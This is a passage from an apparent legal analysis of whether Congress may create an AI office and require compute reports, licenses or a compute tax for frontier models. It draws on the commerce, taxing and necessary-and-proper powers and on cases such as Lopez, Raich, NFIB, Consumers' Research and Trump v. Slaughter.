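The Constitution's text also assumes that Congress will create federal offices. Article II says that the president, with the Senate's consent, appoints officers whose offices "shall be established by Law". The justices in *Slaughter* disagreed sharply about the president's power over agencies, but both sides accepted that Congress creates them. Roberts quoted George Washington, who expected Congress to set up the "great Departments" and the president to appoint people to run them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, wrote that agencies like the FTC would not exist without Congress's power under Article I.

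Thomas's objection in Comstock has little force here either, because an office that administers a valid regulation of commerce carries out the commerce power in the ordinary sense of the words.

That argument depends on Part B or Part C being valid. If a court struck down both, the office would have nothing left to administer. It could probably survive as a research body, since Congress needs information about an industry to decide how to regulate it, but it would be much smaller than its sponsors intended.

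### What a new office cannot do

If Congress passes Part A alone, the office can hire engineers, publish studies, hold workshops and advise the Secretary of Commerce. It can also ask developers for information and offer to test their models. If a developer declines, the office cannot compel it, because Part A neither requires compliance nor sets a penalty. Creating an office and giving it power over private people are separate steps, even when one bill does both, and each needs a listed power behind it.

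Presidents sometimes set up new bodies by executive order, for example by gathering officials into a task force or asking the Secretary of Commerce to put existing employees into a unit with a new name. The Secretary may let the unit use powers that a statute has already given the Secretary, but the unit gets no others. If no statute lets the Secretary license AI models, a "Bureau of Model Licensing" inside the department cannot license them.

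Appointing the head of an agency created by executive order would also be a problem. Since Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Court has held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law must be an officer, appointed in the way Article II prescribes. The president can nominate people to fill offices, but as Sotomayor noted in *Slaughter*, Congress must create the offices. An executive order could therefore create an advisory council on AI but not a regulator.

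### How much discretion Congress may hand over

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from passing it on. Congress may still let an agency fill in the details of a statute. Since 1928 the Court has tested such statutes by asking whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency.

The latest major ruling is the Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (June 27, 2025). A 1996 statute makes telecommunications carriers pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), not Congress, sets the rate each quarter by dividing the programs' expected cost by the carriers' expected revenue. The rate for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2%, so a carrier that expected $100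 million in revenue from covered services had to pay $25.2 million. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that the payments were taxes and that Congress could not let an agency levy a tax without a fixed rate or a cap.

The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. To decide whether the statute gave the agency enough guidance, Justice Elena Kagan looked for the general policy that the agency must follow and the limits of its authority. She found both. The FCC has to collect an amount "sufficient" for the programs, meaning neither too little nor too much. It may subsidize only services that are affordable, widely used and important for education, health or safety, and only for the groups that Congress named. Kagan also repeated that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decisions will affect the whole economy than when they concern a narrow technical matter.

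This test is lenient. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, the Court has struck down only two statutes for delegating too much power, both in 1935. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's concurring opinion in that case lists laws from the government's first years that gave officials broad discretion. One, from 1790, let them license "any proper person" to trade with Indian tribes, under whatever rules the president prescribed.

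Part B of the example statute should pass easily, because Congress has fixed who must report and how often, and the office mostly has to design the form. Part C is weaker because it specifies which models need a license but not the grounds for granting or refusing one. The office's managers could reject a model because they disliked its developer. A court might uphold Part C by reading a standard into it from the rest of the Act, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding a sentence. For example, they could allow the office to refuse a license only when testing shows that a model would seriously help someone build a biological weapon and the developer's safeguards do not prevent it.

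The 1996 statute describes the service that the fund supports as "evolving" and requires the FCC to update the definition as technology changes. Consumers' Research argued that this let the agency rewrite its own mandate. The Court disagreed because the criteria for choosing services stayed the same while the services changed. Congress could use the same method for the compute threshold in an AI statute, letting the office change the 10^26 figure but requiring it to keep covering the models most capable of causing a specified kind of harm.

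In the same decision, the Court let the FCC rely on a nonprofit company, owned by an association of carriers, to estimate costs and revenue, because the company only makes recommendations and the FCC decides. But in 1936 the Court had struck down a law that let some coal producers set binding rules for their competitors. The FRONTIER Act's plan to license outside organizations to check developers' safety work would likely be acceptable on this point as long as a federal official made the binding decisions. If a private auditor's refusal could keep a rival's model off the market with no appeal to the government, the plan would look more like the coal law.

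The test is the same for a commission and for an office inside the Commerce Department. In 2025 Justice Kavanaugh thought it perhaps should differ. He did not object to giving discretion to officials the president controls, but wrote that giving it to independent agencies raised serious questions under Article II. A year later the Court largely removed that difference by putting most independent agencies under the president's control.

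The three dissenters in the FCC case, Justices Neil Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito, wanted a stricter rule. Gorsuch returned to the subject in *Slaughter*, urging the Court to start enforcing the limits on delegation now that presidents will control so much of the power Congress has given away. He doesn't have a majority, but a drafter who wants an AI statute to last for decades should write tighter standards than the present test requires.

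### Who may dismiss the people in charge

Some advocates of regulating AI want a commission rather than an ordinary government office, because they would not trust any one president to decide which models reach the public. Congress traditionally made commissions independent by giving their members fixed terms and letting the president dismiss them only for a good reason. The Court upheld this arrangement for the FTC in Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), and Congress used it for dozens of agencies.

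That route is now closed for an agency with real regulatory power. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026 the Court ruled against her, six to three. It held that the commissioners' protection against dismissal violates the separation of powers and overruled whatever remained of Humphrey's Executor.

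Roberts reasoned that Article II gives the executive power to one president, who cannot be responsible for subordinates he cannot dismiss. The FTC uses that power when it makes binding rules for businesses, decides cases against them in-house and sues them in federal court. Sotomayor replied that the Constitution never mentions a power to dismiss officers, apart from impeachment, and that the Necessary and Proper Clause lets Congress structure the offices it creates. She cited McCulloch for Marshall's view that long practice can settle a doubtful question. The majority answered that the First Congress had settled this question in the president's favor. Congress's power to create an office therefore does not include the power to decide when a president may fire the person who runs it, at least if that person exercises executive power.

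An AI commission that ran Parts B and C would write rules about reports, decide license applications and sue companies that broke the law, so it would fall squarely within this holding. If Congress included the old protection against removal anyway, the Court would probably strike it down and leave the rest of the statute in force, as it noted it had done in earlier cases. The commission would keep all its powers, and the president could fire its members at will. Legislators who did not want to give a president that much control would have to say so in the text, for example by making the licensing power lapse if a court strikes down the protection. Repairing the law later would be hard. As Gorsuch pointed out, a president can veto a bill that takes power away from him, so Congress may need two-thirds of both houses to recover what it gave away by a simple majority.

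The decision left some questions open. Congress may still create independent bodies to help with its own work, and the Court cited earlier language that distinguishes purely investigative and informative powers from enforcement. An AI board that only studied models and reported to Congress might therefore keep its members' protection, while an office in the Commerce Department handled the rules and penalties.

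The Court also treated the Federal Reserve, the central bank, separately because it may follow in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy without being under the president's full control. The bank in McCulloch is therefore a possible model for independence, but it won't help an AI commission, which has no comparable tradition. On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court ruled for a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes that ruling as upholding the governors' protection from removal, while *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls it a narrow ruling on the administration's failure to let her argue her case.

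The decision changes little for an office inside Commerce, because an under secretary whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms would normally serve at the president's pleasure anyway. The law is less clear for lower officials. If Congress let the Secretary appoint the head of the AI office, that person might count as an "inferior officer", and the Research Service notes that *Slaughter* left open whether Congress can still protect such officers from removal and whether the president can dismiss them directly.

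Congress can still make a commission harder for one president to direct. The Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present before the agency acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees. Each of these works by stopping the agency from acting, which can also stop licensing. If a president fired enough members of an AI commission to leave it without a quorum, companies would still have to file their reports under Part B, but nobody could issue a license under Part C. Every new covered model would stay off the market until the Senate confirmed replacements, so a quorum rule meant to restrain the president would let him block new models. Congress could prevent this by treating a license as granted if the commission missed a deadline, but a president who opposed licensing could then effectively end it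 by firing the same members.

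## The commerce power as the main ground

Parts B and C of the example statute rest most obviously on Congress's power in Article I, Section 8 to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations, and among the several States". A company that sells access to its AI model in fifty states is engaged in interstate trade, and a law that sets the terms of sale regulates that trade directly. Marshall had to infer a power to charter the bank, but a similar inference is mostly unnecessary here. Congress needs the Necessary and Proper Clause only for activities that are not interstate commerce themselves, such as training a model that nobody outside the company will ever use.

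Direct regulation also avoids the dispute over pretexts. In United States v. Darby (1941), a Georgia lumber manufacturer challenged a federal ban on shipping goods made by workers who earned less than the minimum wage. He argued that Congress really wanted to control wages, which he considered a matter for the states. A unanimous Court replied that Congress's motives for regulating interstate commerce were for Congress to judge.

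### Three categories

In 1992 Alfonso Lopez, a high school senior in San Antonio, took a handgun and five bullets to school. Federal prosecutors charged him under a 1990 law against possessing a gun near a school. In United States v. Lopez (1995) the Supreme Court ruled for him, five to four. It was the first time since the New Deal that the Court had found a federal law on private conduct to exceed the commerce power. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion sorted the earlier cases into three categories of things that Congress may regulate:

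- **Channels of interstate commerce.** These are the routes that trade uses, such as highways, rivers and telephone networks. Congress may keep harmful goods and uses out of them.
- **Instrumentalities, people and things in interstate commerce.** Trucks, aircraft and goods in transit belong here, and Congress may protect them even from a purely local threat.
- **Activities that substantially affect interstate commerce.** The activity itself may take place entirely within one state.

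Most of the litigation concerns substantial effects, because almost any activity affects trade a little. In Wickard v. Filburn (1942), the Court let Congress count those small effects together. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had a federal allotment of 11.1 acres of wheat and planted 23. He fed much of his wheat to his own animals and kept some for flour and seed, so he argued that Congress could not regulate the extra grain. The Court upheld his penalty of 49 cents a bushel because a farmer who grows his own wheat buys less of it. Filburn's share was trivial, but the combined effect of many farmers like him on the national price was substantial.

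Gonzales v. Raich (2005) applied this reasoning to cannabis. California allowed patients to use it on a doctor's advice, and Diane Monson grew six plants at home for her own use until federal agents destroyed them. She and another patient, Angel Raich, argued that Congress could not forbid patients to grow a drug that was never sold and never left the state. The Supreme Court ruled against them, six to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Congress needed only a rational basis for believing that home growing, added up across all such users, would affect the national market it was trying to suppress.

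Justice Antonin Scalia voted with the majority for a different reason. He pointed out that an activity that merely affects interstate commerce is not itself interstate commerce, so the power to regulate it must also come from the Necessary and Proper Clause. On this view, Congress can regulate a local activity, even a noneconomic one, if it needs to do so to make a valid interstate rule work. Scalia thought the ban on home growing met this test because homegrown cannabis looks like any other cannabis and is "never more than an instant from the interstate market".

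Stevens's and Scalia's reasoning give the same result for most regulated activities but require different evidence. Under Stevens's, the government must describe the market and the size of the combined effect, while under Scalia's it must explain why its rule for the interstate market would fail if people could avoid it by keeping the activity at home. Scalia's question is close to the one Engdahl wants courts to ask about every provision of a federal law.

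### Where the commerce power stops

In Lopez, the government argued that guns near schools lead to violent crime, which raises insurance costs and discourages travel, and that frightened students learn less and become less productive workers. Rehnquist objected that the same reasoning would let Congress regulate all crime and all schooling. Having a gun near a school is not an economic activity, and the 1990 law was not part of a wider regulation of the gun trade. The law also did not require prosecutors to show any connection between a particular gun and interstate commerce.

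Congress had also made no findings about the effect on commerce when it passed the gun law. It did make extensive findings for the 1994 federal law at issue in United States v. Morrison (2000). Christy Brzonkala, a student at Virginia Tech, had used that law to sue two football players who she said had raped her. Congress had collected evidence that violence against women kept victims from working and traveling. The Court still struck down the provision allowing such suits, five to four, because the violence itself was not economic and the findings relied on the kind of long causal chain it had rejected in Lopez. Good findings therefore help when the regulated activity is economic, but they cannot turn a noneconomic activity into an economic one.

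After Lopez, Congress rewrote the gun law to cover only guns that have moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affect it, and federal appeals courts have upheld the new version. An AI statute could easily include a similar requirement, called a jurisdictional element, for instance by covering only models trained on chips that have crossed a state or national border. But in 2011 Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Scalia, warned that Congress could regulate almost any object if one past trip across a border is enough.

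NFIB v. Sebelius (2012) added another limit. The government argued that people without health insurance still need care and pass the cost to everyone else, so their decision not to buy insurance substantially affects commerce. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that the power to regulate commerce "presupposes the existence of commercial activity to be regulated". He contrasted the uninsured with Filburn, who was growing wheat. The four justices in the joint dissent agreed that the commerce power could not be used to make people buy something, which made five votes for that limit.

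Like Filburn, a company that trains a large model is already in the business being regulated. It might object that Part B forces it to act by requiring a report. But ordinary regulation often requires businesses to do things, such as label food or keep wage records, and Roberts was concerned with whom Congress was regulating, not whether the rules required paperwork.

Part B's cluster trigger comes a little closer to the NFIB limit, since someone could own a very large cluster and leave it switched off. But that owner has already bought the machines, whereas Congress regulated the uninsured because of purchases they might make later. A similar argument arose over the Corporate Transparency Act, which requires companies to report who owns them, because some of those companies do no business.

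### Four models

**A paid model sold across state lines.** Suppose a California company charges customers in Ohio a monthly fee to use a model that runs in a Virginia data center. The service is a thing in interstate commerce, and it reaches customers through the internet, which federal appeals courts treat as a channel of that commerce. Part C can therefore apply to the model's release without relying on the Necessary and Proper Clause, much as federal law bars unapproved new drugs from interstate commerce.

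Part B applies earlier, while the company is still training the model and has nothing to sell. Besides the shipping ban, the Court in Darby upheld wage rules for people making goods for interstate sale, and a duty on employers to keep records showing that they had followed those rules. It treated the records as a means of enforcing a valid law. A report on a training run could likewise help enforce Part C. If Congress passed Part B alone, the government would instead have to rely on training's effect on the market.

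When a developer posts a model's weights online for anyone in the country to download, the lack of a price does not take the release outside the commerce power. In Reno v. Condon (2000), which concerned personal information held by state motor vehicle departments, a unanimous Court called the information an article of commerce and said that its "sale or release" into interstate business was enough for Congress to regulate it. In Caminetti v. United States (1917), the Court let Congress punish people who crossed a state line for an immoral purpose even though no money changed hands.

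A company that has spent enough to pass 10^26 operations usually also has a commercial purpose in releasing the weights, such as attracting customers to its paid services. Congress would need the Necessary and Proper Clause mainly if it tried to stop people from copying weights they already had or running them at home. A developer's better argument would be that publishing weights is speech, because the First Amendment limits Congress even when the commerce power plainly applies.

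**A model trained and used inside one company.** Suppose a trading firm trains a model to write its software and never lets an outsider use it. Part C does not apply because the firm releases nothing, but Part B does, and it has to rest on substantial effects. The comparison with Filburn is close, because a firm that builds its own model has less reason to buy one, just as Filburn had less reason to buy wheat. A single training run of this size may also cost so much that the government hardly needs to add together the effects of many firms.

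Scalia's reasoning in Raich supports the reporting duty at least as well. A firm can train a model for its own use and decide months later to sell it, and a copy of the weights can leave the firm in much less time. If in-house models were exempt, any developer could avoid reporting by saying it had no plans to sell. The Necessary and Proper Clause would then support applying the duty to in-house models to keep the rule for commercial models effective. A law that required a license even for internal use would be harder to justify, although Raich allowed Congress to forbid people from possessing marijuana in their own homes.

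**A university training run in one state.** Suppose a state university trains a model on its own cluster for teaching and research, and no one outside the state uses it. This is the hardest of the four cases because the project looks like education, which Rehnquist named in Lopez as a subject that federal power should not take over. If the model does what commercial models do, the university is still producing something that has a national market, as Monson was. In Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison (1997), a case about a Maine summer camp, the Court saw no reason to exclude nonprofits from the commerce power.

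But suppose the model predicts river levels and has no commercial equivalent. *Wickard* is a poor fit, because the university isn't replacing anything it would have bought. The government would have to rely on the Necessary and Proper Clause instead, arguing that a reporting system needs to cover all large runs because officials can't tell from outside what a model is for. That argument is plausible for requiring a short report but much weaker for requiring a license. A judge who shared Kennedy's and Alito's reservations in *Comstock* would want evidence that exempting universities would damage the system.

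The equipment is another connection to interstate commerce. A cluster needs about 100,000 chips to reach Part B's trigger if each performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. No university could obtain that many without buying across state lines. In Katzenbach v. McClung (1964), the Court relied partly on out-of-state food to apply federal civil rights law to a family restaurant in Alabama. Still, a university's equipment purchases don't obviously make everything it later does with the equipment commerce.

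The university's status as part of a state government does not add much difficulty. *Printz* protects state officials from having to run a federal program, but it does not exempt a state from a rule that applies equally to private parties doing the same thing. *Reno* confirmed this by upholding a federal privacy law that applied to state motor vehicle departments.

### The government's campaign against state AI laws

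The Trump administration opposes heavy regulation of AI, yet it has made some of the strongest statements in favor of federal power over it. On December 11, 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order says that state laws sometimes regulate beyond the state's borders, "impinging on interstate commerce". It told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Attorney General created the task force on January 9 in the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).

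In court, this argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that judges have inferred from Congress's commerce power. It stops states from discriminating against interstate trade or burdening it too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI wrote that it expected the task force to rely on this doctrine.

The doctrine is a weak basis for challenging most safety laws. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), pork producers challenged a California law that barred the sale of meat from pigs whose mothers had been kept in tight confinement, although nearly all of those pigs lived in other states. The Court held that a state law is not invalid just because it has large effects elsewhere. Under an older test, from Pike v. Bruce Church (1970), a challenger can still win by showing that the burden on interstate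 commerce clearly exceeds the local benefit, but that is difficult.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) said that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. It asked Congress to preempt, or override, burdensome state AI laws. Congress can preempt state laws only by using one of its own powers, and the Court added in Murphy v. NCAA (2018) that a preempting law must regulate private parties rather than simply give orders to states. An administration that wants such a law must therefore believe that Congress may regulate AI developers, whether or not the interstate argument defeats a state law.

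The word "development" makes the concession broader than necessary, since the administration could have said instead that *sales* of AI are interstate. If development is inherently interstate, then so is the trading firm's training run, and arguably the university's. The same document advises Congress against creating a new federal rulemaking body for AI, which would rule out most versions of Part A, but it offers this as policy advice and gives no constitutional reason.

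None of this binds a court or a later administration. The government could also consistently say that AI development is interstate commerce and that a licensing law violates the First Amendment. Claiming that a state law burdens commerce is a smaller concession than the March statement, since a state can burden trade by regulating something local, such as the equipment on trucks passing through. But the campaign does make it awkward for this administration's lawyers to argue that Congress has no commerce power over AI.

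Judges have said little about this, partly because the Justice Department has not pressed the point. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, claiming in part that the law regulated people outside Colorado and burdened interstate commerce. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, but its complaint relied only on the Equal Protection Clause. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) noted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the complaint did not mention the law's interstate effects.

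The court paused the Colorado case on April 27 without deciding any of the constitutional claims, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). xAI was to file a new request within 28 days of the state issuing final rules or replacing the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado's legislature then rewrote the law and removed many of the provisions at issue. EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation, thought this might make some or all of the claims moot (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*).

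Two other xAI lawsuits don't raise the commerce question. In California, xAI challenged a law that makes developers summarize their training data, citing the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the trial court refused to suspend the law and that xAI appealed. In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on AI tools that make nude images of people, citing only the First Amendment. The Justice Department filed a statement in that case in August warning that heavy state rules could slow the industry, but it took no side on whether to suspend the ban, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. On September 4 the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the ruling did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on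 the merits.

The government has therefore neither won nor lost a ruling on whether state AI laws violate the Commerce Clause in any of these cases. Its critics mostly object to the executive branch acting without Congress. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog objects that the order sends lawyers to fight state laws without a clear command from Congress to displace them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on November 29 that EPIC argues no president or agency can erase state AI laws. Someone could accept both objections and still think Congress has the power to override those laws.

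### The narrower meaning of "commerce"

Some originalists think the Court misread the commerce power long before Raich. In his Lopez concurrence, Justice Thomas argued that in the 1780s "commerce" meant buying, selling and bartering, plus transporting goods for those purposes, but not farming or manufacturing. He pointed out that the Constitution uses the same word for trade "with foreign Nations," where it could not sensibly mean manufacturing. He also thought that a power over everything that affects commerce would make many other listed powers pointless, since bankruptcies and counterfeit coins affect commerce too. Randy Barnett, the law professor who argued Raich's case before the Supreme Court, reached a similar definition by surveying how people used the word in the debates over the Constitution.

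The Court once took a similar view. In United States v. E. C. Knight Co. (1895), it refused to apply federal antitrust law to a company that had gained control of nearly all the country's sugar refining, because refining was manufacture and commerce came afterwards. If training a model is a kind of manufacture, Part B would have been vulnerable under that reasoning.

Other scholars read the word more broadly. In Gibbons v. Ogden (1824), Marshall said that commerce was more than traffic and included "intercourse", meaning dealings between people in different states. The law professor Jack Balkin, who also calls himself an originalist, builds on that older sense. Samuel Johnson's dictionary, which Thomas quoted, gives both "intercourse" and "trade", so it doesn't settle the matter. Thomas's point about manufacturing "with" a foreign nation is a good argument against calling production commerce,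 but it doesn't show that Congress may never regulate production as a means of regulating trade, and he accepts that it sometimes may. In Raich he required an obvious and direct relation between the local rule and the interstate one, but no other justice joined his dissent.

Under the narrow reading, Congress could still regulate the model sold in Ohio, because selling across state lines is commerce under any definition. Its power over weights given away free would be doubtful, since nobody buys, sells or barters them. Congress could probably still require reports from companies that sell models, as a direct means of policing their sales. The trading firm and the university would have a strong argument that Congress could not regulate them, because their only link to trade is their effect on someone else's market. McCulloch would also matter much more, since Congress could reach training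 only as a means of regulating sales and would have to show that the two were closely connected.

A cautious sponsor could instead attach the reporting duty to the sale, barring anyone from selling a covered model across state lines without having reported its training run. Thomas's definition would allow this more easily than Part B as written, although models that nobody sells would go unreported. Part C would face a further objection from Barnett, because an official could refuse a license and so impose a ban on the applicant. Barnett thinks the power to regulate trade among the states originally let Congress set rules for how people traded but gave it much less power to forbid the trade.

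## Taxing, spending and defense as grounds

If the Court read "commerce" as narrowly as Justice Thomas does, the trading firm and the university would probably fall outside the commerce power. Other enumerated powers do not depend on trade. Congress can tax people who sell nothing, attach conditions to the money it gives out, and prepare the country for war. A sponsor could cite these powers alongside the commerce power in case the commerce argument fails.

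### What the government may require along with a tax

The first clause of Article I, Section 8 lets Congress "lay and collect Taxes". Congress may tax activities that it has no power to regulate. Supreme Court cases about lotteries, drugs, child labor, guns and gambling have determined how much regulation can accompany a tax.

In the 1860s, federal law required people who sold liquor or lottery tickets to buy a federal "license". Some sellers who had not bought one argued that Congress could not license a trade that their states restricted or banned. In the License Tax Cases (1867), the Court agreed that Congress may not authorize a trade within a state in order to tax it. It upheld the fee anyway, because the "license" was only a receipt for a tax and gave the holder no permission to sell. The state could still prosecute the holder.

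A 1914 narcotics law required sellers to register, pay $1 a year and sell only to buyers who used an official order form. C. T. Doremus, a doctor in San Antonio, supplied 500 heroin tablets to an addict without the form and argued that the form requirement had nothing to do with a one-dollar tax. In United States v. Doremus (1919), the Court upheld the law, five to four. It reasoned that a rule that comes with a tax needs only "some reasonable relation" to the taxing power, and that the forms made it harder to sell untaxed drugs in secret.

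The Court found a limit three years later in Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co. (1922). Congress had taxed factories that employed children under 14 at 10 percent of their net profits for the year, and a North Carolina furniture company had paid $6,312.79 because it employed one boy. Chief Justice William Howard Taft called the tax a penalty for breaking a labor rule that Congress, under the law of the time, had no power to make. A company owed the same share of its profits whether it employed one child for a day or hundreds all year. It owed nothing if it did not know the child was under 14, and Labor Department inspectors helped enforce the law.

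A tax may still discourage what it taxes. In Sonzinsky v. United States (1937), a gun dealer who had not paid a $200 annual tax under the National Firearms Act of 1934 argued that Congress really wanted to suppress the trade. A unanimous Court replied that every tax discourages something to some extent, and that it would not examine Congress's motives for a tax that raised some money. In United States v. Kahriger (1953), the Court upheld a tax on bookmakers, who also had to register and list their employees and places of business. It said it would intervene only against provisions "extraneous to any tax need". In 1968 the Court held that gamblers could refuse to register if doing so would incriminate them, but this matters little to AI developers because companies have no privilege against self-incrimination.

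In NFIB v. Sebelius (2012), five justices upheld as a tax the payment that people owed for going without health insurance, although Congress had called it a penalty. Chief Justice Roberts contrasted it with the child labor tax. For most people the payment was far below the price of insurance, it did not depend on knowing wrongdoing, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collected it. It was also expected to raise about $4 billion a year. People who paid it instead of buying insurance had obeyed the law.

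Under these cases, the payment must work as a tax, meaning it raises some revenue and does not simply punish people for breaking a rule. Each duty that comes with it must also help the government find who owes the tax, work out how much they owe, or collect it.

### A tax on compute

If Congress charged developers $1,000 for every 10^24 operations they use in training, a developer would owe $100,000 for a run of 10^26 operations. On chips that perform 10^15 operations per second, that run would take about 28 million chip-hours and cost about $56 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The tax would add less than a fifth of one percent to that cost.

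The charge would pass the Court's tests easily because it raises money, rises with the amount of training, and does not depend on what the developer knew or intended. The trading firm would owe it even without customers. The state university would probably owe it too. In New York v. United States (1946), the Court let Congress tax mineral water sold by the state on the same terms as mineral water sold by anyone else.

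The IRS would need to verify the number of operations a developer reports, so it could ask how many chips the developer used, how long they ran and at what share of full speed. If the records show 50,000 chips running for 58 days at 40 percent of full speed, the run took about 10^26 operations. A developer that had reported 6 × 10^25 and paid $60,000 would owe another $40,000. Auditors would also need to know who ran the training, where the machines are and when the run began and ended. A compute tax can therefore support nearly everything that Part B of the example statute would ask about a training run.

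The taxing power cannot justify collecting all the information a safety regulator would want, because some of it, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon or how secure its weights are, does not affect the tax due. Congress could make some of this information relevant by halving a $100,000 tax for developers who pay an outside laboratory to test their models. A developer claiming the discount would have to prove that the test took place, much as companies document their research spending to claim a tax credit. But any developer could skip the test and pay the full tax.

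Part B's other trigger, the ownership of a large cluster, fits a compute tax badly. Congress could require a data center that rents out its machines to report its customers' usage, as banks report the interest they pay, but an owner whose machines sit idle has no taxable training to report. A tax on owning the machines would probably be a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. A state with 3 percent of the population would have to supply 3 percent of the money even if it had no clusters. An annual tax on the *business* of operating large clusters would avoid this requirement, as long as the rate was the same everywhere.

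The power to collect a tax does not let an official refuse a developer permission to train a model. A developer that has filed its return and paid has met the tax's requirements, and a blocked training run produces no tax revenue.

The National Firearms Act comes closest to a license based on a tax. A buyer of a silencer or short-barreled rifle had to send the government fingerprints, a photograph and a description of the weapon, and wait for approval before taking possession, according to *Silencer Shop Foundation v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives* (N.D. Tex. 2026). For decades courts accepted this as a way of collecting a $200 tax on each transfer. On that precedent, Congress could forbid a developer to start a large training run before filing a form and paying a tax. Officials also had to reject buyers who could not lawfully own the weapon, but that prohibition came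 from another law. An official who rejected a training run as too dangerous would likewise need a valid safety law to apply, and the taxing power does not supply one.

Federal law taxes liquor but forbids people to distill it at home. The government defended the ban as protection for the liquor tax, since home stills are easy to hide. In McNutt v. Department of Justice (2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the ban exceeded the taxing power, mainly because it raised no revenue.

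Congress could instead try to get the effect of a license with a tax. Suppose a developer that knowingly trains a model of more than 10^26 operations without the AI office's approval owes 10 percent of its profits for the year. A company with $5 billion in profits would owe $500 million whether it did one such run or ten. Apart from its subject, this tax is the same as the child labor tax, and a court would probably strike it down. A very high tax on every operation is harder to judge. At $1 million per 10^24 operations, the tax on a run of 10^26 would be $100 million, more than the assumed cost of the computing. The $200 gun tax of 1934 was worth roughly $5,000 in today's money and was meant to make the weapons unaffordable, and the Court upheld the Act. But in 2012 Roberts pointed to the modest size of the insurance payment and did not say how large a tax can be before it becomes a punishment.

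### Registration after the tax is gone

A current dispute concerns whether a registration requirement remains valid once the tax it supports is cut to zero. On July 4, 2025, President Trump signed a budget law that cut the National Firearms Act's $200 taxes on making and transferring silencers, short-barreled rifles, short-barreled shotguns and some other weapons to $0 from January 1, 2026. Congress kept the registration rules, the $200 taxes on machine guns and explosive devices, and an annual tax of $500 or $1,000 on businesses that deal in the weapons.

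Gun owners, manufacturers and advocacy groups sued on the day of the signing, and 15 states later joined them. The South Carolina Attorney General's *Amended Complaint* argued that the Supreme Court had upheld the registration rules only as an aid to raising revenue. On August 5, 2026, Judge James Hendrix of the Northern District of Texas agreed. He reasoned that a tax has to produce some revenue, and that the rules, which once helped collect a $200 tax, no longer do so because the tax is now $0.

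The Justice Department had three fallback arguments. It first argued that the registration forms help the government collect the annual tax on businesses. Someone who keeps registering new silencers, for example, may be an unlicensed manufacturer. Hendrix answered that the Act has a separate registration system for businesses, and that the disputed rules apply to buyers who owe no business tax.

The government then made the same point under the Necessary and Proper Clause. It reported that in 2025 officials had turned down 691 applications over problems with the business tax. Hendrix compared that with the 2,195,034 weapons transferred that year and found that at most 0.03 percent of transfers had any connection with the tax. He added that if such a weak link were enough, Congress could tax grocers $1 and then require fingerprints from everyone who wants broccoli.

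The broccoli example is persuasive. The percentage is weaker evidence, since the forms may catch few tax evaders because they deter evasion. The result may also depend on which test a court applies. Following the Fifth Circuit, Hendrix asked whether the rules were "plainly adapted" to collecting the business tax, and treated this as a stricter test than the rational relation the Supreme Court required in *Comstock*. A federal judge in Missouri noticed the conflict in a similar case, *Brown v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives* (E.D. Mo. 2026), and told both sides to be ready to argue which test applies there and whether the taxing power lets Congress impose registration on people who pay nothing into the Treasury.

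The government's last argument was that Congress could have passed the same rules under its commerce power. Hendrix refused to consider whether it could have. He read the whole Act, including its preamble and its place in the tax code, as an exercise of the taxing power alone, and he thought a court may not uphold a statute under a power that Congress did not invoke.

This part of the ruling is the most open to attack. When Congress required people to buy health insurance, it included findings in the law about interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court upheld the payment owed by those who did not buy it as a tax. The Court also said in Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co. (1948) that a law's validity does not depend on which power Congress recites. Hendrix replied that in both cases the Court had found signs in the law or its history that the power Congress had not recited fit. That is true, but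 a law about making and selling weapons also has obvious signs of commerce.

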